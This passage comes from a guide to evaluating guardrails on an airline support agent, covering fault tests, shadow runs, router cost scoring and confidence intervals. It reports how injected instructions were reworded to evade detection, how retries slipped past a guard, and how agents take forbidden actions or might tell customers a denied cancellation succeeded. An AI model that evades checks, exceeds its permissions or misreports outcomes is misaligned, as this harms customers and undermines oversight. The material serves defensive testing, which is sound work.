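An agent can fail an honest customer by taking a forbidden action as well as by refusing a valid request. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which pairs adversarial conversations with legitimate ones, therefore also counts forbidden actions on legitimate requests. For example, an agent might approve a valid refund but pay it as store credit to an account that the policy doesn't allow. Three open-weight models took forbidden actions on 4.35% to 6.76% of legitimate requests, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash took none.

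### Customers who try to cheat

Tests should include simulated customers who lie about the facts that the rules depend on. Kang and colleagues used CRAFT, a published set of 20 airline attacks in which customers invent reasons they qualify. They ran each attack four times against a GPT 5.4 agent. The attacks succeeded in 20.0% of runs without a guard (16 of 80), 12.5% with PolicyGuard (10 of 80) and 8.7% with PolicyGuide (7 of 80). The two guards differ by only three runs, which could easily be chance.

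Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) simulated an attacker who knows which model an agent uses and plants instructions in material the agent reads. The attacker tried several wordings on one half of the recorded runs, picked the one the model noticed least, and used it on the other half. The share of runs in which GPT-5.4 recognised the attack fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. The airline's testers should be allowed to adapt in the same way, and the final score should come from fresh attempts.

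### Timeouts, bypasses and retries

The next tests deliberately break parts of the assembled system.

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The verifier times out | Cancellations wait, while baggage questions still get answers |
| An old version of the app sends messages straight to the model, skipping the router | The rule check on the cancellation function still applies |
| The agent repeats a denied call ten times | The check denies every attempt, and the software then stops the agent or calls a person |
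| The agent tries another function with the same effect | That function has the same check |
| The booking system returns a wrong date without an error | A later comparison with the original record reveals the mismatch |

Retries can completely change a guardrail's test result. PolicyGuide, for example, intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. Kang and colleagues tested this from points in 13 saved airline conversations. One contained a recorded interception, and in the other 12 the researchers withdrew the agent's authorisation to change data so that PolicyGuide would intercept the first attempt. A test with only one attempt per message would have given PolicyGuide a perfect score. But when the researchers forced ten retries in each conversation, all 130 went through, as did all 13 attempts to switch to a different forbidden function.

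*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench that replays an agent's run with a chosen tool fault. Across 120 scenarios, bad data that arrived without an error message was a major concern. The workbench injects one fault at a time, so the airline would have to test combined faults separately, such as a router and a verifier that both fail because they share a model provider.

Bhatti and Vaddina's results also show why a test should measure the final harm as well as the detector's accuracy. They used recorded runs to work out what would happen if a system switched to a fallback whenever the first model failed to notice an attack. One attack made GPT-5.4 less likely to notice it, but it reduced harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points because one of the fallbacks resisted most attacks. Without that fallback, the same attack increased harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points.

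### Live traffic without enforcement

Before switching the guards on, the airline can run them on live requests and record their verdicts without acting on them. QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), the abstract of a talk by the Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng, describes such shadow runs. Airbnb found through them that one configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages. It also used a language model to label real traffic and kept a separate set of examples for final tests. The abstract gives no error rates.

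Observation is much better for finding false blocks than misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, reviewers can read all 145 or so that the guard flags and find the 100 acceptable ones. The five misses are among the 9,855 requests that the guard allowed, so a random sample of 500 of those would contain only 0.25 misses on average. The airline should look where misses are likely, for example by reviewing every completed cancellation of an economy ticket more than 24 hours old.

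Observation also can't show what happens after a block, because the real conversation continues as if the guard weren't there. The airline could begin enforcement with a small share of customers and watch for repeat contacts.

### Retesting after a change

Changing the model may change how well a guardrail works. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that withheld results when the documents didn't contain the answer. With Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents admitted they didn't know the answer to 24.4% of unanswerable questions without this guardrail and 83.7% with it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for those two, but raised the share only to 17.3%.

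If an airline moved from Haiku 4.5 to one of these stronger models, its agent might therefore be more likely to disregard denials. The rule check would still stop a forbidden cancellation, but the agent might tell the customer that the cancellation had gone through.

Changes to the rules need the same tests. *Agenra* (2026), a paper on a language for agent permissions, reports the effects of 67 systematic alterations to policies. Five of the altered policies permitted too much, 22 blocked legitimate work, two did both, 31 gave the same verdicts as before and seven were invalid. Testing only for forbidden actions would have missed most of the faulty policies, so the airline should rerun both halves of every pair.

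### Scoring a router by the cost of its errors

Accuracy counts every wrong destination equally. A better score uses a table that compares correct destinations with chosen ones, and assigns a penalty to each kind of error. In this invented example, two routers handle the same 1,000 requests. Each cell shows the number of requests for router A, then for router B, then the penalty per error.

| Correct destination | Sent to policy pages | Sent to refund function | Sent to a person |
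|---|---|---|---|
| Policy pages (800) | 790, 750 | 8, 20 ($1) | 2, 30 ($6) |
| Refund function (180) | 15, 4 ($20) | 165, 168 | 0, 8 ($6) |
| Person (20) | 10, 1 ($100) | 5, 1 ($100) | 5, 18 |

Router A is right 96.0% of the time and router B 93.6%. If *Nᵢⱼ* is the number of requests that belong at destination *i* but go to *j*, and *cᵢⱼ* is the cost of that error, the average cost per request is

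Σ*Nᵢⱼcᵢⱼ* / *N*,

where *N* is the total number of requests. This comes to $1.82 for router A and $0.53 for router B. Router B makes more mistakes, but most of them send a customer to a person unnecessarily, while router A strands 15 of the 20 customers who need one. A useless router that sent everything to the policy pages would still be 80% accurate, at a cost of $5.60 per request.

The costs are estimates, so the airline should check whether the ranking holds for other values. Router B remains cheaper even if stranding a customer costs only $1. The sample size is a bigger concern because the last row has only 20 requests. The airline could test 200 requests of each kind, then weight the error rates by how common each kind is in real traffic.

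### What a small test can show

Small samples also limit what the published figures for Claude Code's auto mode can show. Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions, which is nine misses. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

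with *z* = 1.96. For nine misses in 52, it runs from about 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take roughly 220 cases.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled, and it applies only if future cases resemble the tested ones. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, it missed 81% of the unauthorised actions, a rate far outside the interval. Testing a wider range of cases can therefore be more useful than testing a larger number of similar ones.

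A result of zero needs a different calculation. If each attack succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

None of the 720 prompt injection attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded. According to the announcement quoted by Willison, the testers used 72 scenarios, so each model faced each scenario ten times on average. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But if a model that resists a scenario once always resists it, the repeats add no information, so the effective sample is 72 and the bound is about 4%.

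The truth is probably somewhere between. With *m* attempts per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2.3%. Even this bound gives little information about an attacker who invents a new kind of scenario.

Reddy and colleagues found that their rule checks raised success by 12.4 points in 250 runs, with an interval of 4.0 to 21.2. When they repeated the experiment with 750 runs, the gain was 12.3 points, with an interval of 4.1 to 21.3. Tripling the runs did not narrow the interval because both experiments used the same 50 tasks, but it did make it less likely that the original gain was a lucky result on those tasks.

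### Guards that miss the same cases

Suppose the airline uses three guards that each miss 20% of forbidden actions. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% (0.2³) of forbidden actions get past all three. If they all miss the same actions, the combined miss rate is still 20%, so two of the guards add no protection.

False blocks add up more predictably. If three guards each wrongly block 2% of acceptable actions, independently of one another, and any of them can stop an action, together they block about 6% of acceptable actions (1 − 0.98³). Each new guard can therefore annoy more customers without catching any more unacceptable actions.

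The errors of two guards can also overlap partially. Suppose each guard catches 80% of forbidden actions, but the second catches only half of those the first misses. Together they miss 10% of forbidden actions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

At the airline, code that reads the booking record and a verifier that reads the conversation will probably make different mistakes, while two verifiers that use the same model and text will probably make the same ones. To check this, the airline should run every guard on every test case, even after one has blocked the action, and count the cases that all of them miss.

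### Testing a router on unfamiliar requests

A router that chooses between models should do better than sending everything to one good model, but the result of this comparison depends on how researchers pick that model. LLMRouterBench, a large routing benchmark, uses whichever model scored best on the test data. A deployer can't do this, because it requires knowing the results in advance. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much better this method makes the single model look.

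Their main dataset contains 393 harmful requests in seven categories and answers from 44 models. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges did. They drew pools of two, three and five models from the 44, and also used the full set. For each pool, they trained a router to predict from a request's text which model was least likely to give a harmful answer, and tested it on categories excluded from its training. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

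| Models in the pool | Best single model, chosen on test data | Single model, chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks worse than a single model chosen with hindsight, but slightly better than one chosen fairly. Hindsight biases the comparison more when the test requests are less familiar. When the researchers split the requests at random, choosing with hindsight reduced the single model's measured harm by 0.003 to 0.030, or 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. When they held out whole categories, the reduction was 0.045 to 0.113. (The table comes from a separate run, where the smallest gap was 0.043.) With a random split, the model that did best in training is usually close to the best in the test, so hindsight adds little.

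Almost none of the router's small advantage over the fairly chosen model came from routing. For pairs of models, 98.2% of the average gain came from using the router's predictions to choose a better single model for all requests, and for larger pools, all of it did. The median difference between the router and the fairly chosen model was zero.

Routing worked on familiar requests. When the data was split at random, the router beat even the model chosen with hindsight, by 0.015 to 0.036. It was worse at predicting harmful answers in new categories, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.86 in familiar ones. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SCRouter's classifier also did worse on unfamiliar data, recognising far fewer security requests from new sources.

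The size of the bias varied a lot between datasets and also depended on the judge. Bhatti and Vaddina found a large bias on only one of the seven safety datasets they checked, although three passed a statistical test they had fixed in advance and four passed another they added later. With all 44 models, the bias fell from 0.113 to 0.012 when they used only one of the two judges. Hindsight made no difference on LLMRouterBench's own data and full set of models.

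On AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks hidden in an agent's data, the gain from hindsight was 0.003 to 0.004 with random splits and 0.027 to 0.028 with held-out groups of tasks. A perfect router could have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, because one model already resisted nearly every attack. The attack also arrives in a tool result, after the router has chosen a model.

These results are a reason to doubt routers that choose among general-purpose models by predicting harm, especially for new kinds of request. Bhatti and Vaddina didn't test the routers in ChatGPT or Claude, which may still be useful. Fable's fallback, for example, is meant to stop attackers from using a powerful model's skills while still letting everyone else benefit from them. Giving everyone the weaker model might be just as safe, but a score that counts only harm doesn't measure what ordinary users would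 lose. In the main dataset's pool, the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

The results also don't apply to routing a refund question to the booking record or an exception to a supervisor, because switching models can't supply the record's information or the supervisor's authority.

An airline that wants to route between models can still use the method. It could set aside all requests about strikes and bereavements, then use the remaining requests to train the router and choose the single model. It could then compare the two on the requests it set aside, using the costs in its routing table. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend also reporting the best model in hindsight, clearly labelled as such, and publishing the result for each request so that others can repeat the comparison.
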